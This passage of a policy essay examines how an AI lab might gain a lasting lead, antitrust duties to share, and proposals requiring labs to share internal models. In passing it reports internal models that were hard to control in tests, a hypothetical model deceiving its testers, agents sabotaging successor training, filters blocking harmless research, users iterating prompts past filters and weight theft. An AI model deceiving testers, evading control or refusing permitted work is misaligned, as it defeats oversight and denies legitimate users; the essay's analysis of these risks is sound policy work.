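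Copying models wouldn't close every gap. A country whose labs matched American models cheaply, as DeepSeek nearly did, would still need chips to run them and businesses to use them. Sytsma thinks China could gain an advantage through deployment and construction even without the best models.

Besides military power, the model leaves out alliances, third countries and any loss of control over AI. It also keeps the strength of copying constant. If copying became easier as the gap grew, as Sytsma allows in a footnote, the gap could become very large and then stop growing. The model treats each economy as an efficient competitive market, so it can't represent a lab that overcharges its customers or keeps its best model to itself, which are both central concerns in regulating a company.

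### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson's argument for Forethought needs less machinery. Economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, which preserves their relative sizes. If AI and robots could do all work, a country could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output, and growth might keep speeding up. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect a large acceleration. The illustration uses the formula

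Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger economy grows faster. Suppose k is 0.01 and the leader starts with twice the follower's output.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |

In year 50 the formula gives the leader infinite output, so it can describe only a period before physical limits take over.

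Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other three-quarters formed one trading bloc, the bloc would outgrow the United States. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States could pass that threshold, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A similar rise in American output relative to the rest of the world's would take the American share from 25% to roughly 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. But Britain is a mixed precedent, because its lead later eroded as other countries copied its machinery.

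Copying is also the objection Davidson finds strongest. Spies and hackers can steal models, customers can train their own models on another model's answers, and engineers can take a robot apart. Ordinary business spreads technology too. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most by putting their AI to work abroad. If a German manufacturer used an American model to learn how to build better robots, the robots and the factory would both be in Germany.

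To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Davidson expects a government to try that mainly if a small group seized power or if an alliance wanted to shut out its rivals, as American controls on chip exports already do to some extent. So a US-led bloc outgrowing authoritarian countries is more plausible than the United States outgrowing everyone else.

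### Suppliers and slow construction

No country can make advanced chips alone. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest patterns on the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. A supplier that nobody can replace can raise its prices, ration its output or keep selling to the leader's rivals. In Sytsma's terms, this would lower μ, because the same income would buy less hardware. Halving μ from 0.05 to 0.025 in the earlier example raises the β needed for a runaway gap from 0.6 to 1.4, a value outside the model's range. Strong suppliers could turn a widening lead into a shrinking one if the lead depends on buying hardware.

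Davidson replies that a leader could survive a break with its suppliers. If the end of trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It would recover its earlier output in about nineteen months if output doubled every year, compared with nearly half a century at today's pace of one doubling every thirty years.

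This reply's weak point is its assumption that everyone loses equally. Suppose a leader with 60% of world output loses two-thirds of its output, while the rest of the world keeps ASML and TSMC and loses only a third. The leader's share drops to 43%, and it can no longer outgrow the others. Its threat to stop trading would then be much less convincing, so the suppliers could demand better terms.

Suppliers have less power over a short lead in software. Chips already in the leader's data centres keep working after deliveries stop, and researchers can use them to improve its models. Hardware limits the leader more over several years. A chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5, according to the estimates Sytsma uses. A three-month lead could end before either opened. Governments might also use the leader's dependence on suppliers to enforce rules, but they would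 have to act together.

### Making a lead permanent

A country far ahead in technology might lose its lead once it reached the limits of what technology can do, because others could then catch up. Davidson argues that it could still stay dominant by taking resources that nobody owns, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of the solar system's energy would keep that share of the energy after its technological lead had gone.

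It is less clear that space could make a country dominant in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries anticipated the expansion into space. It would need a winner-takes-all advantage to claim a larger share, and Davidson leaves open whether one exists.

A company faces a harder task than a country, though it could keep its technology secret more easily. It would first need to monopolize frontier AI, perhaps by automating research before its rivals and then buying most of the available chips. It would then need to use that monopoly to build factories and machines before another lab caught up. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months.

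Davidson first estimated that such capital would take about a year to double, in which case the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. According to a later note in the essay, much faster doubling is more plausible if a burst of software progress comes first. The company would still have to build all this on some government's territory, and that government would have strong security reasons to stop it.

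## When does the law already force a monopolist to share?

A leader would find it harder to make its lead permanent if other companies could use its best model. Existing law lets American and European courts order a monopolist to share something it owns. They have mostly done so when the owner sold a service to some customers and refused it to others. This precedent helps an app developer more than a rival lab, and it hardly applies to a model that the leader keeps for its own use.

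### The St. Louis bridges

The American cases begin with the rail crossings over the Mississippi at St. Louis. From 1889 the financier Jay Gould and a group of railroads bought them up. They acquired the Eads Bridge and its connecting lines, then the competing Merchants' Bridge, and finally a company that ferried rail cars by boat. Congress had tried to keep the Merchants' Bridge independent by barring shareholders of other railway bridge companies from owning its stock, but later dropped the condition.

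In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the railroads. It held that their combination violated the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, largely because the city's geography left outside railroads with no other practical way into the city. The Court had broken up Standard Oil a year earlier, but breaking up the terminals would have lost the savings from running them as one system. It instead ordered the owners to let other railroads use the system on equal terms, and threatened to dissolve the combination if they refused.

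Maurer and Scotchmer argue in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine* that equal terms alone would not have solved the problem. The terminal company also paid no dividends and charged just enough to cover its costs. Otherwise, its owners could have charged everyone, including themselves, a high price and taken the money back as profit.

This remedy is hard to apply to a lab that owns its model alone. When several railroads share a bridge, a court can let an outsider use it on the same terms as the members. A sole owner has no such terms to extend, because any price it charges itself is only an internal accounting entry.

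### Power lines, telephones and ski lifts

Courts later applied the idea to single owners anyway. Otter Tail Power sold electricity to towns in the upper Midwest. When some towns wanted to run their own utilities, the company refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other suppliers' power to them, although it carried power for other customers. In 1973 the Supreme Court largely upheld an order requiring Otter Tail to deal with them.

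The fullest test comes from a federal appeals court, in the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983). As Project DISCO, a technology policy blog, quotes it, the test has four elements:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor its use.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

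In the early 1970s, MCI was building long-distance lines and needed AT&T's local networks to reach its customers. AT&T refused some of the connections. MCI obtained an injunction, but when an appeals court lifted it, AT&T immediately dismantled the connections it had made. In internal documents, AT&T had discussed using delay to gain time.

MCI won on access to the local networks, which its president testified were physically impossible to duplicate. It also won on the quality of the connections. AT&T had insisted on an arrangement that its own study found would degrade service and raise costs, so an owner can break the law by giving poor access as well as by giving none. But MCI lost its claim to use AT&T's long-distance lines to cities it did not yet serve. MCI was itself in the business of building such lines, and the court saw no good reason for it to use AT&T's in the meantime. The court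 ordered a new trial on damages.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Aspen Skiing* (1985) depended on motive. One company owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen, another owned the fourth, and for years they had sold a joint ticket. The larger company repeatedly demanded more of the proceeds, then cancelled the ticket. It even turned down what was in effect an offer to buy its lift tickets at full retail price. The Court upheld a jury verdict for the smaller company, which received treble damages. It reasoned that a firm that turns away profitable sales may be accepting a loss now to weaken a competitor.

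The doctrine has been weak since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* in 2004. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon, the established local telephone company in New York, to lease parts of its network to rivals at cost-based prices. Verizon failed to fill many of their orders, and regulators made it pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the rivals. A law firm that was a customer of one of those rivals then sued Verizon under antitrust law and lost.

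Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion put *Aspen Skiing* at or near the outer limit of liability. Verizon had never dealt with its rivals by choice, so the Court could infer nothing about its motives from its reluctance to do so. Verizon also did not sell the network parts to anyone else; they existed "only deep within the bowels of Verizon". The Court added that it had never recognised an essential facilities doctrine and did not need to accept or reject one in this case, because regulators could already compel access.

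That last reason doesn't apply to AI, because no American agency has a general power to make a lab serve a customer. The Supreme Court has said that antitrust enforcement is more useful where no regulator does the same job. But Maurer and Scotchmer report that judges go out of their way to decide such cases on other grounds, so anyone relying on the *MCI* test today starts at a disadvantage.

### The MCI test applied to a frontier model

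Suppose a lab sells access to a frontier model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software query the model, but the lab refuses to serve a competitor.

The first element, a monopolist, is missing today. Anthropic has 55% of business spending on model APIs, and American courts seldom find monopoly power at a share like that. A lab with a decisive lead would probably qualify. A lab with the only model able to do some valuable task might also qualify, if a court treated that task as a separate market.

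Whether the competitor could duplicate the model depends on which competitor is seeking access. An app developer can't afford to train a frontier model, but it can usually switch to another lab's, and a model with close substitutes isn't essential. The developer's claim would become strong if the leader pulled so far ahead that other models were no longer adequate substitutes.

A rival lab is in much the same position as MCI was with the long-distance lines. It builds frontier models itself and wants the leader's model only until it catches up. It could argue that catching up has become impossible, but it could prove this convincingly only once the lead was close to permanent, when a lawsuit would probably come too late.

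Denial is easy to show when a lab closes an account. *MCI* also supports a claim over worse service, which for a model could mean slow responses, low usage limits or an outdated version. Denial would be harder to show if a lab sold its model to everyone but forbade them to use it to build competing models, because customers would have access for most purposes.

Feasibility should be the easiest element to prove. Verizon had to design new systems before rivals could use its network, while a lab's API already exists. The lab's best excuses would be security and a shortage of chips. The Seventh Circuit cited an older case that allowed the owners of a produce building to turn an applicant away for lack of space. A lab could similarly argue that it lacks chips, but it would have to explain why the shortage fell on a competitor.

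### The European cases

The European Union's Court of Justice set a demanding test in *Bronner* (1998). A small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted a dominant rival to deliver its paper through the rival's home-delivery network. According to Noerr's *Easier access to non-essential digital platforms and other facilities*, the applicant must show that the network has no actual or potential substitute and that a refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the applicant. The refusal must also lack an objective justification. The publisher had little chance because it could use the post and newsagents instead. It also had to show that a second network would be unprofitable even for a publisher of the incumbent's size, not just that it was too small to afford one itself. A startup that could not afford to train a frontier model would meet the same objection if a larger company could afford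 to.

The Court relaxed this test in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused to make Android Auto work with the energy company Enel's app for finding and reserving charging stations, and Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), such a refusal can be illegal even if the app can do business without the platform. It is enough that the platform would make the app more attractive and that Google developed it for others to use as well.

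Google at first replied that it had no template (a ready-made design for connecting an app) for electric-car charging apps. The Court held that in such a case a dominant company must develop one within a reasonable time, and may charge a fee for it where appropriate. The company can refuse if the connection would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) notes that the ruling seems to go further than the earlier *Microsoft* case, which required a company only to document connections that already existed.

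Under the judgment, *Bronner* still applies to facilities that a company built only for its own business. The reason, according to slides from Copenhagen Business School (2025), is that companies will invest less in facilities over the long term if rivals can easily claim a share. The Court considered this concern much weaker for a platform designed from the start for others to use.

A model that a lab uses only internally therefore falls under *Bronner*. A rival would have to prove that the model had no actual or potential substitute, and the existence of another lab close behind the leader would be evidence against that. American law gives a similar result, since the court in *Trinko* treated the fact that the owner did not sell the services to the public as a reason against liability.

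A lab that sells its older models and keeps the newest one for internal use is harder to classify. When Google refused Enel access to Android Auto, the platform was open to outsiders only for media and messaging apps. The legal scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, in Chillin'Competition's *Case C-233/23, Android Auto (II)* (2025), concludes that opening a facility for one purpose now removes the protection of *Bronner* for other purposes too. On that reading, a rival could argue that the lab's whole family of models is one platform, already open. The lab would answer that the newest model is a separate facility, never offered to anyone. I think a court would side with the lab only if the model really is separate from the service it sells. The argument would be less convincing for a new version running behind the same API.

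Both legal systems thus make it safest never to sell the model. A reader of Ibáñez Colomo's post asked whether dominant firms would now keep their platforms closed to stay under the stricter test. Ibáñez Colomo replied that it was difficult to say, and that such an effect might be hard to detect.

### Windsurf, Google and WhatsApp

The closest AI dispute concerns Windsurf, a startup whose tool for writing and reviewing software relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude. In April 2025 Windsurf had annualised revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. Within a month of press reports that OpenAI and Windsurf had agreed a deal, Anthropic told Windsurf it would lose direct access to some Claude models within five days.

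*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) records Anthropic's reasons. A spokesperson said the company was prioritizing "sustainable partnerships" when it allocated capacity, and co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Ramzanali and Rajan add that Anthropic had a further incentive because it sold a competing coding agent, Claude Code.

OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive in a $2.4 billion deal, and another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of the business in July 2025. By November Windsurf offered more than 20 models, and its default model was based on Claude.

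Anthropic's cut-off of Windsurf resembles *Aspen Skiing*, because Anthropic stopped selling Windsurf something it sold to the public. But Anthropic had only about 40% of business spending on model APIs in 2025, and Windsurf could use other labs' models. If chips were scarce, Anthropic could have sold the capacity to someone else, so the refusal may have cost it nothing. That possibility weakens the inference about motive on which *Aspen Skiing* rested.

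A company in Windsurf's position would have an easier case under European law because it would not have to prove that Claude was indispensable, though it would still have to prove that Anthropic was dominant. EU courts usually presume dominance at a market share of 50% or more, so Anthropic's 55% share in 2026 could trigger that presumption if a regulator defined the market as model access for businesses.

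A court can also order sharing to repair the damage from another offence. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to give qualified competitors, which may include AI companies, parts of its search index and some data on how people use its results. Google appealed in January 2026. Ordering sharing as a remedy avoids the difficulties of *Trinko*, but it requires an earlier violation, so a court could not use it against a lab that got ahead through better research alone.

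The European WhatsApp cases are about access to customers. In October 2025 Meta announced terms that would shut general-purpose AI assistants out of WhatsApp's business interface from January 2026, while its own assistant stayed in the app. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms, and the European Commission opened its own case. In February 2026 the Commission said it intended to impose interim measures. *Android Auto* should help the regulators, because Meta built the interface for other businesses to use.

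Interim measures let both authorities act within months, before deciding whether Meta had broken the law. But the ban also affected OpenAI, so opening WhatsApp or Google's data to AI companies could strengthen a leading lab as easily as its followers.

### The AI neutrality proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to set a general rule, so that customers would not have to prove monopoly power case by case. They take the idea from net neutrality, which stops broadband companies from favouring some internet traffic over the rest. Under the rule described in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*, a lab that offers an API could still sell different levels of service at different prices, but it could not discriminate among customers within each level.

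The draft statute borrows its central language from the Communications Act of 1934. It prohibits "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, speed, usage limits, reliability or access to model versions. The prohibition extends to customers that the lab owns or has invested in. A lab also could not:

- bundle a model with a product that the model does not need;
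- favour its affiliates when computing power is scarce;
- charge customers for switching models or using several at once;
- use an outside app's confidential business information to compete with it.

It would have to publish its prices, its reasons for denying service and its policies on service quality.

The draft does not require a lab to serve companies that foreign adversaries control or that appear on government sanctions and security lists. It also makes exceptions for legal compliance and for preventing fraud and security incidents. The last exception needs rewording because, read literally, it means the statute does not require a lab to protect against fraud. The aim is presumably to let a lab refuse service in order to prevent fraud.

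How such a rule would be enforced is mostly undecided. Congress could give the job to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Federal Communications Commission or a new agency, and could let states and private parties sue. Ramzanali and Rajan think the FTC might also be able to write the rule under its existing powers, but they expect a legal challenge. They have little faith in voluntary promises.

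They say the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, but the draft doesn't define "similarly situated", so Anthropic could argue that a company about to join its main competitor was in a different situation from an independent startup. The draft also has no size threshold, so it would bind a small company with a single model as well as a dominant lab. It covers only those who "offer" a model, which leaves out a lab that keeps all its models to itself.

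### Investment, supervision and price

*Trinko* makes the standard objection to forced sharing, which is that a company will invest less if it must share the result, and its rivals will invest less if they can use what it built. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) criticises the deference to monopolists that follows from this view. A narrower reply is that the objection is weaker when the company sets the price. Verizon had to lease its network at a price based on cost, while the neutrality rule would let a lab choose its own price and keep the profit. The lab would mainly lose the ability to favour its own apps.

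A neutrality rule that let every company rent the leader's model on fair terms could make the market for apps more competitive. But fewer companies may then pay to develop an alternative, which could leave the economy more dependent on the leader and fewer labs able to challenge it. This effect on rivals is more troubling when the worry is a decisive lead.

Scalia's second objection was that forced sharing turns judges into "central planners" who must set prices and other terms. This objection is weaker when a product has a published price, since a judge can order the lab to sell at that price. Quality is harder to enforce. After Verizon's failures, regulators required weekly and even daily performance reports. Someone would have to monitor a lab's response times, usage limits and model versions in much the same way, which is a job for an agency. Scalia also warned that forced dealing could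 help competitors collude. Published prices avoid private negotiations, but they make it easier for three or four large labs to follow one another's increases.

Equal prices do not guarantee fair competition either. Suppose a lab spends $2 to run a task on its model and charges every app $8, including its own. Each app spends another $3 on its own work, so an outside app must charge at least $11. The $8 paid by the lab's own app stays within the company, whose real cost is only $5. The lab can therefore charge customers $9 and earn $4 per task, while an outside app would lose $2 at that price. The lab earns $6 when an outside app buys from it, but it might accept the lower profit to drive the outside apps out. Preventing this would require controlling the price itself or barring the lab from the app business.

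## Should a lab have to share models that it keeps for itself?

The AI neutrality proposal and most refusal-to-deal law apply only to a lab that already offers its model to someone. A lab with a large lead may do better by keeping its newest model for its own research. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that the model Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. Sottiaux said Astra had let OpenAI bring some of its plans forward by six months.

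In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) worries that leading labs will stop selling anything close to their best models. To release a model, a lab has to build filters against misuse, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies and train the model for tasks like designing slides, none of which advances its research. As research speeds up, each week of delay from this work means more lost progress. New releases could also become unpopular if each one threatens another group of jobs.

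A lab could keep its newest model to itself and still bring in money to pay for chips. It could go on selling older models, or cheaper ones trained on the newest model's answers, and show the newest one privately to investors. It would probably lose some sales, though not all of them.

### The gap between internal and public models

Outsiders may get a weaker model than a lab's own staff because the lab never releases its best one, releases it months later, or sells a version with extra safeguards. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that Anthropic gave its staff the first version of Claude Mythos on February 24, 2026, and had still not released it to the public four months later. The post warns that some safety laws may lengthen such delays. California's SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to publish a report on catastrophic risks before it releases a frontier model. Because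 this duty begins at release, it gives a lab a reason to delay. In 2026 the US government also restricted some releases directly.

Safeguards can leave outsiders able to do less than a lab's own staff, even when both use the same underlying model. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that labs have often not deployed safeguards internally. Outside researchers have complained that the filters on Claude Fable, a model Anthropic sells to the public, blocked harmless work on small experimental models.

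Jacob Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart in METR's report on Anthropic to estimate how far the company's best internal model was ahead of its best public one. Between late February and late September 2026, the gap averaged about 5 points on a capability index. The index has no natural unit, so the figure is more useful for tracking the gap over time than for judging its size. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so the gap would be larger if a small team had the model earlier.

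The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has modelled how much more such a delay would matter if AI sped up research. In its model, the newest AI makes software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028, while AI that is three months older makes it about twice as fast. By February 2029, the newest AI makes it 84 times as fast and the older AI 9 times. All these numbers are speculative.

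By November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release future frontier models at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, who said the strongest internal models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some insiders thought this was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. One option under discussion was to keep frontier models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business and science.

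OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, supports Anthropic's point. Mills attributes the hack to unreleased models, so keeping them internal did not prevent harm to people outside the lab.

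### Three ways to require sharing

The simplest proposal, made by Cotra in Planned Obsolescence, is that labs must let anyone buy any model they use internally. It sets no price or deadline, though the wording suggests that sales would begin when internal use does. A third party would check compliance. Cotra pairs this rule with a requirement that companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing that.

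Two variants set the timing of release by making it a condition of internal use. Brinton would let labs use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Patel would ban a lab from using a model to build its successor until the model has been on public sale for at least 90 days. Patel is amending a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days that did not require the lab to release the model during it. Patel would let the lab stop the public version from helping with frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to get ahead during the wait.

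*Internal model transparency* is narrower. Once a lab deploys a model internally, it would have to serve that model to researchers at other labs, and possibly to trusted evaluators, but not to the public. The aim is to stop labs from gaining an advantage over one another by automating research. Open questions include which companies would qualify and how to stop a lab from charging its rivals an absurd price.

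*Total research transparency* goes much further. It is part of AI 2040, a plan the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field, until 2040. The plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China. Companies would do their frontier research in special data centres and publish what they did there, including model designs and training methods. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that data centres serving customers would remain private.

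Outsiders could also buy computing time in the research centres and run experiments on the latest models, with the same access as a company's own researchers. The plan would keep some things secret from everybody, above all the models' weights (the trained values of their parameters), because anyone who copied the weights could run the model without supervision. To make theft harder, the plan would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. Users would bid for this capacity at auction, and a copy of everything they sent out would go into a free public database.

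That limit slows theft but doesn't rule it out. A model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A thief who had the whole connection could send that out in about 32 days, but would also have to disguise the weights as something else in the public record.

| | Public sale | Internal model transparency | Total research transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Anyone | Researchers at other labs, perhaps trusted evaluators | Anyone |
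| Access to what | Every model the lab uses internally | Every model the lab deploys internally | Code, designs, methods and experiments, plus use of the models but not their weights |
| When | No date in Cotra's version; 90 days before research use in Patel's | From internal deployment | Almost immediately |
| Price | Not set | Undecided | Public record free; computing time and data transfer for a fee |
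| Who checks | A third party | A regulator, who checks that rivals can use the model | American and Chinese auditors, and the public |

### How sharing changes the incentive to automate research

Suppose labs A and B are each deciding whether to spend $4 billion on a model that automates AI research. If only one lab can use such a model, its products improve faster and it takes $6 billion in profit from the other. If both labs can use one, neither takes profit from the other. The table shows each lab's gain or loss in billions of dollars, first without sharing and then with a rule that lets each lab use the other's model at running cost.

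| Who automates | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 0 |
| Only A | A: +2, B: −6 | A: −4, B: 0 |
| Both labs | A: −4, B: −4 | A: −4, B: −4 |

Without sharing, A does better by automating, whether or not B does. If B doesn't automate, A gains $2 billion instead of nothing, and if B does, A loses $4 billion instead of $6 billion. B faces the same choice, so both labs automate and lose $4 billion each, though both would be better off if neither did. With sharing, A pays $4 billion for a model that helps B just as much. Each lab would rather let the other pay, so the race stops without any official having to decide which models are dangerous.

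This result depends on the price of access. B would pay almost $6 billion to avoid falling behind. If A could charge $5.9 billion, A would come out $1.9 billion ahead and B would lose $5.9 billion, which is nearly the same outcome as having no rule.

Whether A would build the model under a sharing rule also depends on what else the model is good for. If ordinary customers would pay more than $4 billion for it, A would build it even if it had to share. Models that can automate research are also good at writing software, which already earns Anthropic far more than $4 billion. A sharing rule would therefore weaken one motive for automating research but leave another large one, sales to customers, in place. It might do more to stop one lab from pulling far ahead than to slow the labs down.

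Real labs also have different strengths. If the lab with the best scientific data could rent the best coding model from a rival, it could build a better scientific model than that rival. Labs already take this possibility seriously. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI's staff had used Anthropic's coding tool shortly before the launch of GPT-5.

### Dangerous capabilities

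A model that is useful for research may also help a customer make a biological weapon or hack into a bank. Selling it to everyone would let more people do these things, which is the main reason labs give for holding models back.

Patel replies that a model too dangerous to sell is too dangerous to use for research, and compares the lab to someone who thinks a dog is too dangerous for the park but leaves it at home with a baby. Patel argues that if a lab's monitoring can't catch the model helping someone build a weapon, the lab can't rely on it to catch a group of AI agents sabotaging the training of the next model.

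The argument is convincing when the danger is that the model has bad aims of its own. It is weaker when the model does what its users ask, because then the danger comes from the users. A lab can vet a few thousand employees and dismiss the ones it distrusts, but it can't do that with hundreds of millions of customers, some of whom will keep trying prompts until one gets past the filters. Patel describes the problems of public release as a subset of those a lab must solve before using a model for research, but stopping such customers is partly a separate problem.

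*Beware delaying public deployment* defends release more cautiously, accepting that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. The effect over several years is less clear, because release also shows people what the models can do and gives defenders time to prepare. If delay makes public models improve in one big jump, society may be less ready than if they had improved gradually. The post rates the risk of catastrophe from Mythos-level models as quite low, so its conclusion may not apply to the models that worried staff in November.

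A lab could also share in stages. In biology, refusing dangerous requests hinders defenders relatively little, so a lab could keep strict filters for almost everyone. In cybersecurity, defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, so vetted access is more attractive. Anthropic took this approach with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations responsible for important software and infrastructure access to Mythos.

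*Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that limited release of this kind probably loses most of the benefits, since the public learns little about what is coming. That may be true of public awareness, but a few dozen well-chosen users could do much to check a dominant lab if they included the government, rival labs and independent evaluators. Project Glasswing chose organisations for the software and systems they protect, so they may not be the ones best placed to restrain Anthropic.

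Another compromise is to let the lab delay sharing. In the example of the two labs, suppose that the $6 billion advantage builds up evenly over a year. If B got access after three months, A would have gained only $1.5 billion from its $4 billion investment. A would profit from automating only if it kept the model to itself for more than eight months. But if research were speeding up, the advantage would build up unevenly, and a three-month delay that looks harmless now could later be long enough for A to open a gap that B could not close.

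### Copying the model and its methods

Rivals with access to a model can use it to catch up, either by training their own models on its answers or by having it do their research. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest downside of release, because it shortens the time left to prepare for more powerful AI and shrinks the leader's lead. It suggests blocking customers from using the model for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

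Such a filter suits some of the proposals, but it would defeat internal model transparency, whose whole purpose is to help rivals with their research. A contract could let rivals use the model for research and forbid them to train on its answers, but that ban would be hard to enforce once the model had written half of a rival's code. Patel's version, with refusals, would give customers everything except the ability that does most to widen the lead, though the leader would still have to wait 90 days and let outsiders see roughly what it had built.

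Total research transparency would also reveal the methods. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of AI 2040 objected that somebody might discover and publish a way to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on large data centres would then be of little use. The reader wanted governments to restrict such knowledge to researchers with security clearances, as they do with nuclear weapons.

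The plan's supporters replied that AI 2040 would both publish new methods and slow their discovery. One commenter estimated that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of computing power, which would keep small groups from doing much alone. Another asked how a deal could last if only the American and Chinese governments knew a dangerous secret, since either could use it covertly. A co-author added that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

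Secrecy may also protect less than its advocates hope. The AI Futures Project's very rough guess is that about 67% of progress in methods would leak to covert projects under total transparency. If only auditors could see the research, and the researchers went home at night, about 47% would still leak. Reducing that to 14% would require keeping researchers and auditors on a sealed site with no way to send information out. If these guesses are roughly right, much of what covert projects would gain from full publication would reach them under ordinary secrecy anyway. The project admits that its authors aren't security experts.

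### Checking what a lab shares

A lab that had to share its best model could serve a worse one under the same name. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) offers one way to detect this. A lab would send an auditor a *hash* of each new version of a model, which is a short fingerprint computed from its exact weights. The lab could then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90.

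An auditor enforcing a sharing rule could compare hashes in the same way to confirm that customers and employees were using identical weights. But the lab could still apply stricter filters to outsiders or allow them less computing time per question, so the auditor would also have to run the same tasks on both versions and compare the results. If the lab never filed a hash for a secret model, the auditor would have nothing to compare, and somebody would have to inspect what the lab's computers were running.

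This requires unusual access. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its employees. This is a useful precedent, but Anthropic acted voluntarily. Its redactions also prevented readers of METR's assessment from checking most of the evidence, though METR was free to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

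In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, who works at METR, describes an earlier, more limited exercise. METR sent companies a list of questions, each of which had to relate obviously to the risk of AI acting against its developers' wishes. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss them. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

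Total research transparency would make compliance far easier to check, because rival researchers could look at the records and complain as soon as they saw a violation. Cotra thinks this would be "a very tall order", since the companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up part of its lead over China. The fallback is auditing by third parties with deep access, which may be enough for a simple sharing rule because the auditor needs to know only which model the staff are using, not how the lab made it.

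Price is easier to observe than quality. Unless a sharing rule limits price, the leader could choose its competitors by deciding how much to charge. Liberty reports that OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices in August 2026. Over 250 working days, that comes to $150,000 per researcher, or $150 million for a lab with a thousand of them. A rival lab could pay that, though a university department would struggle. If the leader charged ten times as much, the same lab would pay $1.5 billion a year, and only the largest rivals could keep up.

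### More equal rivals make a slowdown harder

Sharing keeps a lab's rivals close behind it, which stops any one lab from becoming too powerful but also leaves the leader less time for safety. Suppose a lab is six months ahead and discovers that its newest model deceives its testers. It could pause for three months to investigate and still be in front. If its rivals could rent the same model, it might lose the lead by pausing. Cotra acknowledges this conflict in Planned Obsolescence, and this is one reason the proposal there doesn't try to keep every company at the same level.

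Sharing could also bring back labs that had dropped out of the race. This would probably speed up overall AI progress in the short term, and more companies would have to agree to any slowdown. If the number of labs rose from three to six, the number of pairs that had to trust each other would rise from three to fifteen.

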